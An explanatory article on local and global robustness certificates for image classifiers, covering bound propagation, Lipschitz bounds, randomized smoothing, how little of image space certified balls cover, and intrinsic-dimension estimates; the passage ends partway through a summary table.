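# What local robustness certificates for image classifiers guarantee, and how little of the input space they cover

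## What a local robustness certificate states and how it is computed

A local robustness certificate is a proof that an image classifier gives the same label to a particular picture and to every altered version of it, as long as the alteration stays below a stated size. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have worked on such proofs since about 2017, mostly in response to attacks that fool classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice. The subject is also called certified robustness, robustness verification or provable defence.

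A sound certificate holds for more images than any test could run through, but all of them are near-copies of one image. The usefulness of a set of certificates therefore depends on how much of the space of possible images these near-copies fill, and on whether ordinary changes, such as dusk or a different camera, keep an image among them. It also depends on whether the classifier labeled the original image correctly, which the certificate does not prove.

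### Images as points, and distances between them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, giving its brightness, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. When every number is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each image is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is the length of the list. Image space is the set of all such points. Most of the research uses three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, d = 784), CIFAR-10 (thumbnails of animals and vehicles, d = 3,072) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories, d = 150,528 at 224 by 224 pixels).

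Closeness needs a ruler, which mathematicians call a norm. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in each value, add the squares up, take the root. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. All images within distance r of a centre image form a norm ball. With only two values per image, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball a square. (Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, also list the l1 norm, the plain sum of the changes, whose ball is a diamond.)

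The norms allow quite different changes to an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 on the 0-to-255 scale, or ten by 80, or a thousand by 8. An l-infinity distance of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets every value in the image change by up to 8 steps at once. Each of the 3,072 values then has up to 17 options, so the number of distinct image files in the ball around a single image can have almost 3,800 digits. The ball's corners lie at an l2 distance of about 1.74 from its centre, so a proof for an l2 ball of radius 1 wouldn't cover them.

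### Why researchers wanted proofs

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Two research groups independently described such examples around 2013, and many trained networks are vulnerable to them.

Researchers then proposed defences, and others attacked them. The standard attack repeatedly computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels hurt the classifier most, and takes a step in that direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven worked by making the gradient unreliable, so the standard attack failed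 to find adversarial examples that still existed. The paper modified the attack, for instance by replacing a preprocessing step that was hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The modified attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Against several of them, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it means showing that no attack works. A list of failed attacks can't show that, however long it is. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a picture of an eight with 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the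 same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

A certificate covers every point in the ball, regardless of how an attacker might find it, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues describe this line of work as an attempt to get out of a "cat-and-mouse game", and it succeeds within the ball.

### The true label is not in the definition

Write F(x) for the label that the classifier F returns on image x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius r if

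F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ within distance r of x.

A certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance r of a given image x or, with one popular method, guarantees this statistically at high confidence. The certified radius is the r for which the certificate holds. It is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest image with a different answer, which may be much farther away, and usually nobody knows where that image is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that neither robustness nor ease of certification implies the other: a network may be very hard to fool but offer no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivially easy to certify but may have tiny radii.

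The definition compares the classifier's prediction at x with its predictions at nearby images. It does not refer to the true label (what a competent person would say is in the picture). If the network is confidently wrong at x, then, as Brau and colleagues put it, the certificate guarantees only that the network remains confidently wrong in the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the habit of describing a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because it bounds the distance to the nearest image of a different predicted class. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust at every image, with any radius.

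Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Correctness is judged against labels that people assigned by hand, and a misclassified image does not count, however large its certified radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 41.2% for its largest ImageNet model at an l2 radius of 36/255, and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%.

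Definitions of robustness vary. Li et al. and Gowal et al. both include the true label in theirs. This is harmless on a labelled test set, but nobody supplies a label for a new image arriving at a working system. The definition also assumes that the label of the image at the centre is correct for every other image in the ball.

### Pushing intervals through the layers

A ball contains too many images to run the network on each one, so the proof must cover them all at once. Bound propagation does this by starting from the range of values each pixel can take and computing, layer by layer, a range that contains each neuron's possible outputs.

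A toy network is enough to show the whole method. Take an "image" of two values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and a network with two hidden neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum and then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

The output is f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and the network classifies the image as A if f is positive and B if f is negative. For the unperturbed image, h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.1, so f is 0.3 and the classification is A.

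If each pixel can move by up to 0.05, the allowed images form an l-infinity ball of that radius. The first pixel ranges over [0.55, 0.65] and the second over [0.25, 0.35]. Gowal and colleagues give a rule for finding the range of a weighted sum. Its centre is the weighted sum of the input centres, plus any bias, and its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The sum inside the first neuron has centre 0.3 and half-width 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so its range is [0.2, 0.4]. The sum inside the second has centre 0.1 and the same half-width, so its range is [0, 0.2]. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so we only need to apply it to the two ends of each range, and here it leaves both ranges unchanged. The lowest output these ranges allow combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. Because this is above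 zero, the network classifies every image in the ball as A, and we have a certificate.

At radius 0.1 the method fails, even though the network is robust there. The ranges become [0.1, 0.5] and [0, 0.3], and the computed lower bound on the output is −0.1, while the lowest output anywhere in the ball is +0.1. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which can't occur together, since h₁ is lowest when the first pixel is dark and h₂ is highest when the same pixel is bright. The method certifies this network for radii up to 0.075, but the network is robust up to 0.15.

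With two neurons, the bounds are loose by a factor of two. In a deep network this looseness grows from layer to layer, and on an ordinarily trained one the intervals often end up too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by training the network on its own bounds. Their training loss includes the worst case the intervals allow, where the correct class has the lowest score in its range and all other classes have the highest in theirs. They start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly. Training changes the network so that the intervals become reasonably tight.

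A solver can also check robustness exactly by finding the network's lowest output over the ball. It either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice the running time can increase sharply as networks grow. Li and colleagues also cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact radius.

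### Dividing the score by the steepest slope

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a binary classifier answers according to the sign of a score f(x), and suppose K is a Lipschitz constant of f. Moving the image by a distance r changes the score by at most K times r. To flip the answer the score has to reach zero, a change of |f(x)|. So nothing within

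r = |f(x)| / K

can flip it. With f(x) = 0.8 and K = 2 the certified radius is 0.4.

When there are many classes, the numerator becomes the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Under the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues divide this margin by K√2. They include the √2 because one score can fall while the other rises.

The hard part is finding K. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. This product is easy to compute, but for most networks it is far too large to give a useful radius. It can also be exact, as it is in the toy network. There the hidden weights have l2 constant √2, ReLU has 1 and the output weights have √2, so K is 2 and the certified l2 radius is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The image (0.6, 0.45) lies at exactly that distance and has a score of exactly zero, so no larger radius could be certified. The product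 is exact here because the hidden layer's weight matrix is orthogonal up to scale, which means it rotates its input and enlarges it equally in every direction. In the l-infinity norm the product is 4, which gives a radius of 0.075, the same as the intervals gave.

Hu and colleagues keep the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training so that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant K of 1. This constant holds across the whole image space, which is why Cullen and colleagues class Lipschitz methods under global robustness, but each certified radius still applies to only one image. Training also has to produce wide margins, because a network with K = 1 and nearly tied scores has valid certificates with radii close to zero. A wide margin doesn't establish robustness without a known K. Brau and colleagues measured an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, and an l2 perturbation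 of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. By comparison, a network with K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around a CIFAR-10 image.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it treats the network as a black box. It turns this base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label the base classifier is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the image. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before.

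Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the winning label under noise and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer is constant within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If only pA is available, setting pB = 1 − pA simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA at least 0.99, R is at least about 1.16.

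The proof uses the worst-case base classifier among those that answer A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies. When the image is shifted by a vector δ, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of answering A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the shift. This probability is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since such a classifier could exist, no argument from the two probabilities alone can certify a larger ball. Brau and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probabilities gives functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base classifier, and dividing the margin by this constant gives the radius.

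Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common answer as a guess.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the base classifier gives that answer.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit pA that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If pA is above one half, return the answer with radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

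The number of samples limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on pA is still only 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. So no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, even with a base classifier that gives every input the same answer. More samples raise this limit only slowly. The paper gives a round figure of 100,000 samples for reaching 4σ, but its formula gives about 218,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

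More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the image. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1, even though Cohen and colleagues had trained each base classifier on images with the matching noise.

### What each certificate costs, and how certain it is

The unit of cost in the table is the forward pass, one run of the network on one image.

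| Method | Kind of guarantee | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Deterministic | Up to 10 minutes before Gowal and colleagues cut the solver off, on small and medium-sized networks |
| Interval bound propagation | Deterministic | About two forward passes |
| Lipschitz bound | Deterministic | One forward pass |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with probability of at least 99.9% | About 100,000 forward passes: 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one graphics card of 2019 |

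At 110 seconds each, certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take that card about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. Predicting a label without certifying it is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds per image, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can raise that rate by moving images to just inside their certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The smoothed classifier's answer is still the same there, but a small sample can't establish what it is.

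Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. Smoothing does require a lot of computation, but their argument about confidence looks weaker. The 0.1% is an upper bound on the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate, and it is the same for every image. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 100,000 samples, reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

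Deterministic certificates can also be wrong in practice, because the theorems are about real numbers and computers round. Many Lipschitz certifiers also estimate a layer's constant with the power method, an iteration that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a K that is too small and a radius that is too large. Using an iteration that approaches the true value from above fixes this. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that revealed errors an attacker could exploit.

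## The share of image space inside the certified balls

Image space is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, so its volume is 1, and the share of it that a norm ball fills is at most the ball's volume. The share is smaller if part of the ball lies outside the cube, where at least one pixel value would be darker than black or brighter than white.

### One ball

An l-infinity ball of radius ε is itself a cube, with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)^d. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255, the calculation runs as follows:

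- The side is 2 × 8/255 = 16/255, or about 0.0627.
- The base-10 logarithm of the side is −1.2024.
- Multiplying by the 3,072 dimensions gives −3,693.8.

The ball fills at most about 10^-3,694 of image space. The share is so small because an image drawn at random, value by value, falls inside the ball only if all 3,072 values land in the permitted range, and each has a chance of about 1 in 16 of doing so.

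MNIST has fewer dimensions and allows larger radii. Researchers usually test it at 0.1 or 0.3 (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*). Even at 0.4, the share is at most 0.8^784, or about 10^-76. Clipping at the faces of the cube reduces the share a good deal further, because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A black pixel can only get lighter, so its range is 0.4 wide instead of 0.8. If every pixel were pure black or pure white, the share would fall to 0.4^784, or about 10^-312.

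For an l2 ball of radius r the volume is

V = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; when d is even, the denominator is the factorial of d/2. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.5, the base-10 logarithms of the three factors are 763.6 for the power of π, −924.8 for the power of r and −4,229.2 for the division by the factorial. They add up to −4,390.4. The factorial eventually grows faster than the powers of π and r, so the volume of a ball of fixed radius shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. At radius 1, the volume peaks at about 5.3 in five dimensions. A CIFAR-sized image of random static typically lies at an l2 distance of 16 or more from any given image, far outside a ball of radius 0.5.

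| Image size | Norm and radius | Largest share one ball can fill |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.4 | 10^-76 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 10^-3,694 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 10^-4,390 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 10^-226,311 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 10^-296,930 |

Better certificates would not increase this share much. Randomized smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8, and a ball of that radius around an ImageNet image fills at most 10^-209,656 of image space.

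### A million balls

The combined volume of several balls is at most the sum of their volumes, and equals it when none overlap. A million certificates at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore raise the share from 10^-3,694 for one certificate to at most 10^-3,688. For ImageNet, certifying all 50,000 validation images instead of one raises the exponent of the share by less than five.

The same figures also give a lower limit on the number of balls needed to cover the cube. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it is about 10^3,694. This limit is nearly attainable because l-infinity balls stack like boxes. Sixteen of them span each side of the cube, so 16^3,072, or about 10^3,699, are enough to cover it. (This count concerns only coverage; a classifier with more than one label couldn't be constant on every box.) Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, call it impractical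 to cover the input space with a finite set of neighbourhoods. They add that proving robustness in one set of neighbourhoods doesn't imply robustness in unexamined ones.

These calculations treat pixel values as continuous, but image files normally store each value as one of 256 levels. Counting possible files also gives a tiny share. At an l-infinity radius of 4/255, each value has up to nine options, so a ball around one ImageNet image holds up to 9^150,528 distinct files, or about 10^143,640. A billion computers, each testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. But there are more than 10^362,507 possible files of that size, so the ball contains at most a fraction of about 10^-218,867 of them.

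### Why volume may be the wrong measure

Nearly all of the cube consists of static, because pixels drawn uniformly at random hardly ever form a meaningful image (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*). No camera will send such an array to a classifier, and misclassifying one harms nobody. On this view, the relevant measure is the probability that an image the system actually receives falls inside a certified ball. That probability can be close to one even if the balls fill almost none of the cube's volume.

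Suppose, for example, that images have only two values, so that image space is a square of side 1, and that all real images lie on a straight line of length 1 across it. Ten discs of radius 0.05, laid in a row, cover the whole line but fill less than 8% of the square. If we add a third value that is the same in every real image, ten balls of the same radius still cover the line, but they fill only about half a percent of the cube. Each further constant value shrinks the filled share again, but the balls still cover every real image.

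As the objection says, a share of 10^-3,694 by volume implies nothing about the share of real images that certificates reach. But switching to probability doesn't make coverage easy, since it then depends on how many balls it would take to cover the set of real images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, whose method proves a robustness property over the entire cube, including noise, remark that the meaningful inputs generally have no formal description. Researchers can, however, estimate how many dimensions the set of real images has.

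### How many dimensions real images have

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. A set of photographs of one cube turning on one axis has intrinsic dimension 1, however many pixels the camera has. Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold, in image space. Pope and colleagues call this hypothesis controversial but cite a good deal of evidence for it.

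Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring images. On a line, the number of neighbours within a given distance of a point doubles when that distance doubles, but in 26 dimensions it doubles when the distance grows by less than 3%. For each image, the estimator therefore compares the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the distances to closer ones, and the more similar these distances are, the higher the estimated dimension. With k between 3 and 20, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each.

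These estimates of dimension are probably too low, which would make the real images harder to cover with balls than the estimates imply. Some of the evidence comes from the same paper, in which Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures of dogs that a network generated from a list of 128 numbers. They capped the true dimension by freezing some of those numbers. With ten left free, the estimates were close to ten. With 64 free, they ranged from 20 to 32, and with all 128 free they hardly differed from that. The test used 10,000 pictures, and using more would somewhat raise the level at which the estimates stop rising. When the group added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197, and they suspected a shortage of samples. Other estimators didn't settle the matter, since their results for CIFAR-10 ranged from 7 to 96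 depending on the method.

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the intrinsic dimension using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the model moves a noisy image back towards the surface at right angles to it. The method adds a little noise to one image thousands of times, collects the directions in which the model moves the results, and counts how many are independent. This is the number of dimensions that lead off the manifold, and subtracting it from the number of dimensions of the image space gives the intrinsic dimension. On artificial images with exactly 100 adjustable quantities, the method gave 98 and 100, while the neighbour-distance estimator gave 34 to 40. On MNIST, it gave between 66, for the digit 1, and 152, for the digit 9, while the neighbour-distance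 estimator gave 13 or 14.

To check their estimate, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress MNIST digits into a short list of numbers and restore them. The restored digits kept improving steeply as the list grew past 14 numbers, and the gains levelled off around the estimate. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports 66 to 120 dimensions for MNIST, but this is weak independent confirmation because it uses much the same method.

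Diffusion estimates can also be too high. *FiGuRO* (2026), which presents a rival estimator, notes that this happens when the network is too simple for the data. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested several estimators on artificial data of known dimension. For a 900-dimensional set in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of CIFAR-10, the method of Stanczuk and colleagues overestimated the dimension by 2,171 on average, so it must have counted almost every direction as part of the set. Two neighbour-based methods underestimated it by 825 and 891. In a space the size of MNIST, with sets of at most three dimensions, the diffusion method's average error stayed between about 1 and 21. That lends some support to an MNIST figure well above 13. No estimate for colour photographs deserves much confidence, and 26 is best treated as a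 low guess.

### Covering the real images

The low guess is that real images form a 26-dimensional set. Suppose that this set is flat and equally wide in every direction, and that each certified ball is a tenth as wide as the set. If we treat the balls as small boxes aligned with the set's directions, ten of them span each direction, so covering the set takes 10^26 balls. A machine that issued a million certificates a second would need about three trillion years.

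Round balls do worse, because they leave gaps. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, place the centres on a regular grid and find that

(√k · W / 2δ)^k

balls of radius δ are enough to cover a flat k-dimensional set of width W. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, which is the part of the objection that survives: the cost depends on the intrinsic dimension alone. With k = 26 and W/2δ = 10, the grid has about 10^44 balls. A cleverer arrangement would need fewer, but comparing volumes within the 26 dimensions shows that none could manage with less than about 10^37.

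Each assumption could be wrong, making the count too high or too low. A real manifold is curved, which raises the count. The set is also much wider in some directions than in others, and a direction in which it is thinner than a ball needs one ball instead of ten, which lowers the count. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the l2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranged from 3.61 to 18.57. Some pairs of images are therefore at least 18 apart, while a ball of radius 0.5 is only 1 across, so "a tenth as wide" overstates the ball's relative width in the longest directions. The count also assumes that a full-size certificate is available at every centre.

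The number of boxes needed depends heavily on their width and on the dimension of the set. With boxes half as wide as the set, 26 dimensions would take 2^26 boxes, or about 67 million, which is a feasible amount of computing. At 152 dimensions, the highest of the MNIST estimates, it would take more than 10^45 boxes of that width. The covering argument therefore makes it look hopeless to cover the real images with certificates at radii like today's, unless the set is both low-dimensional and very thin in most directions, but it doesn't prove that certificates could never cover them.

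Sensor noise pushes a photograph off any thin surface in every direction, so real images occupy a d-dimensional tube around the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that balls around a fixed number of points on the manifold fill a share of the tube that goes to zero as the number of dimensions leading off the manifold grows. The balls have the same radius as the tube, so each reaches the tube's edge only directly above its own centre, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies near the edge. With 26 intrinsic dimensions out of 3,072, their bound implies that a grid of balls that completely covers the flat set fills at most about 10^-24 of the tube. This bound concerns volume, and real noise arguably doesn't spread evenly through the tube. Still, noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 per value moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 0.55, which takes it out of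 a ball of radius 0.5 around the clean version.

### What follows for reliability

The volume calculation shows that certificates at test images would not add up to a check of every possible input, even if there were many more of them. The calculation covers only a finite list of balls, however. The set of all points where a certificate would succeed can be far larger, and an operator can compute a new certificate for each image that arrives, even if no earlier ball contains it.

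The share of image space inside the certified balls doesn't measure how often a classifier is right about real images. It depends only on the dimension and the radius, so an excellent classifier and a useless one with equal radii have the same share. A classifier can also be accurate even if its training images don't cover the space. By the count above, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too few to cover a 26-dimensional set, yet Pope and colleagues list a best test accuracy of 99.37% as of 2021. In their experiments with generated images of dogs, the number of training images a network needed rose with the intrinsic dimension and barely changed when they enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side. Networks evidently generalize well beyond the immediate surroundings of their training images, but there is no proof that their answers there are correct, and a certificate for one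 image doesn't certify another.

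## What theorems say about certifying the whole space

The images at which a certificate would succeed can fill most of image space, even though a million certified balls fill almost none of it. For example, a classifier might return A if the top-left value of an image is above 0.5 and B otherwise. An image then has a certified radius of at least r, in either norm, when its top-left value differs from 0.5 by more than r. At r = 0.1, this is true of 80% of image space, however many dimensions it has. This section calls these images the certifiable set, because each would get a certificate if someone computed it.

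This is the set that matters to an operator who certifies images on arrival, and several theorems limit how large it can be.

### Some images must fail

A classifier that is locally robust at every image, with any fixed radius, must give every image the same label. Suppose the l2 radius is 0.5 and the classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog". The straight line from the first image to the second can be divided into steps no longer than 0.5. No step can change the label, so the classifier must label the second image "cat" as well, which is a contradiction. Opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are about 55.4 apart, so 111 steps are always enough, and a smaller radius only requires more steps. The same argument works for image files with 256 levels per value, provided the radius allows a change of at least one level.

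Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, conclude from this that the robustness of a classifier that gives more than one answer "cannot be certified". They use a definition by Cohen and colleagues, who call a classifier certifiably robust if "for any input" one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant in some set around that input. Izza and Marques-Silva take this to require the same radius at every input, which the walk rules out. They apply their conclusion to a yearly competition in which verification tools check networks around sampled inputs, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so".

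Izza and Marques-Silva's argument goes too far, as their own example shows. A classifier with a single input switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6946, and the closest training point is 0.7, about 0.0054 away. They call it an error to declare robustness certified for radii below 0.0054, because robustness fails at the switching point for every radius. But a certificate at 0.7 with radius 0.005 is true, and it doesn't apply to 0.6946. The definition also uses the phrase "some set", which may be smaller for some inputs than for others. On that reading, only inputs exactly on a decision boundary lack a guarantee, and in an ordinary network these have zero volume.

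The argument does show that evidence from a sample of inputs cannot establish that a network as a whole is robust. Izza and Marques-Silva also anticipate the reply that inputs near a boundary are improbable. They argue that a distribution inferred from a negligible fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that an improbable input can still occur.

### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already proposed a way out, which is to let the model decline to answer between classes. They write ⊥ for this abstention. Their definition of global robustness is:

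F is ε-globally robust if, for all x₁ and x₂ within distance ε of each other, F(x₁) = F(x₂) or at least one of the two answers is ⊥.

To build such a model, they take an ordinary network with a score yᵢ for each class and a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each score. If j is the winning class, they add one more score,

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε),

and the model abstains when y⊥ is the highest. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3, and both constants are 1. With ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the model answers "cat". Within that distance the cat score can fall only to 4.5 and the dog score can rise only to 3.5. With ε = 1.5, y⊥ is 6 and the model abstains.

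Whenever the model gives an image a label instead of abstaining (⊥), the original network is locally robust at that image with radius ε. Building the model with ε/2 instead of ε makes it globally robust. If two images at most ε apart received different labels, neither of them ⊥, the image halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of both, and the original network would have to give it both labels. The walk from cat to dog no longer produces a contradiction, because it crosses a band at least ε wide in which the model abstains.

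This answers the claim that robustness can't be certified, since a classifier with several labels satisfies a robustness property over every pair of images in the space. But the property doesn't protect the decision to answer. At the edge of the band, an arbitrarily small change can turn "cat" into ⊥, so an attacker can still make the system refuse. (If ⊥ counts as a label, the walk argument applies again.) A model that abstains on everything also satisfies the definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem should be accompanied by a measurement of how often the model answers. For MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, they report a correct and certified answer on 63% of test digits, with the model abstaining or wrong on the other 37%.

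Leino and colleagues hope that training will confine the abstentions to images that don't resemble the data. The distances between CIFAR-10 images don't rule this out. Two images with different labels and certified radii of ε must be more than 2ε apart, and the closest pair from different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample was 3.61 apart, so a radius of 1.8 at each of those images is possible in principle. Leino and colleagues also prove that if some network can certify a finite set of points using slopes measured near each point, another classifier can give those points the same labels and certify them using one Lipschitz constant for the whole space. Their proof divides the space according to the nearest point in the set and uses the distance to the border between differently labelled regions as the score. However, training may never find such a classifier, and one built this way around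 a sample could label new images badly.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier for globally robust networks. To rule out exploitable errors like those in earlier certifiers, it is written in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code.

### Guarantees for confident answers only

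Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen handle the boundary by restricting the property to confident inputs. They define confidence as the gap between a class's score and the highest other score. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if a given kind of change never alters the label of an input that the classifier assigns to that class with a confidence of at least δ. Their program uses an exact optimizer to search for the smallest such δ and returns lower and upper limits on it within three hours.

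A high δ, like a wide abstention band, can leave the guarantee covering few or no real images. One of their MNIST networks has 100 neurons and was trained on attacked images (adversarial training). For l-infinity changes of up to 0.05, the smallest δ was 57% to 58% of the highest confidence that any array of pixels could produce, averaged over the digits. For changes of up to 0.1, it was 80% to 81%, but the highest confidence on any image in the dataset averaged only 73% of that maximum. The guarantee at 0.1 therefore held over the whole cube but typically applied only to artificial arrays, not to any real image of a digit. When all pixels brightened together by up to 0.25, the smallest δ was lower, at 37% to 38%.

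Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen can't restrict the property to meaningful images because they have no formal description of them. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same difficulty for local certificates. Designers want to know about all the relevant balls, but they use balls around a test set as a substitute. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing the inputs with a probabilistic program, a generator made of linked random variables that can draw new examples of a class. The method then estimates the share of generated examples at which robustness fails. The result is statistical and concerns only generated images, so it applies to a camera's images only as far as the program imitates them.

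Checking an existing network for global robustness takes a lot of computation because the analysis has to follow two unknown inputs at once. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) computes ranges at each layer for the network's values on each input and for the difference between them. It measures confidence as a probability and distinguishes two properties. The asymmetric property rules out any pair of neighbouring inputs with different labels if the network is confident about at least one of them. The symmetric property rules out such a pair only if the network is confident about both, which suits a system that sends doubtful cases to a person.

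None of their networks classifies images. The largest has 500 neurons and recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings, each scaled between −1 and 1. For changes of up to 0.001 and confidence above 60%, they proved the asymmetric property over the entire input range in 1.4 seconds. For changes of up to 0.01, the symmetric property held at a confidence threshold of 90%, but at 60% their program found a counterexample.

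*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles networks of up to 9,518 neurons, but its "global" domain for images is a box that extends at most 12/256 from one seed image, about the size of an ordinary certified ball. The property it verifies also limits how far a score can move and doesn't require the label to stay the same. Even so, its method and the simpler one it extends together solved only 33 of 158 CIFAR-10 problems, with time limits of half an hour to two hours per problem.

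| Source | Property | Inputs covered | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | Neighbours never get two different labels, unless one is ⊥ | All | A large network for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet |
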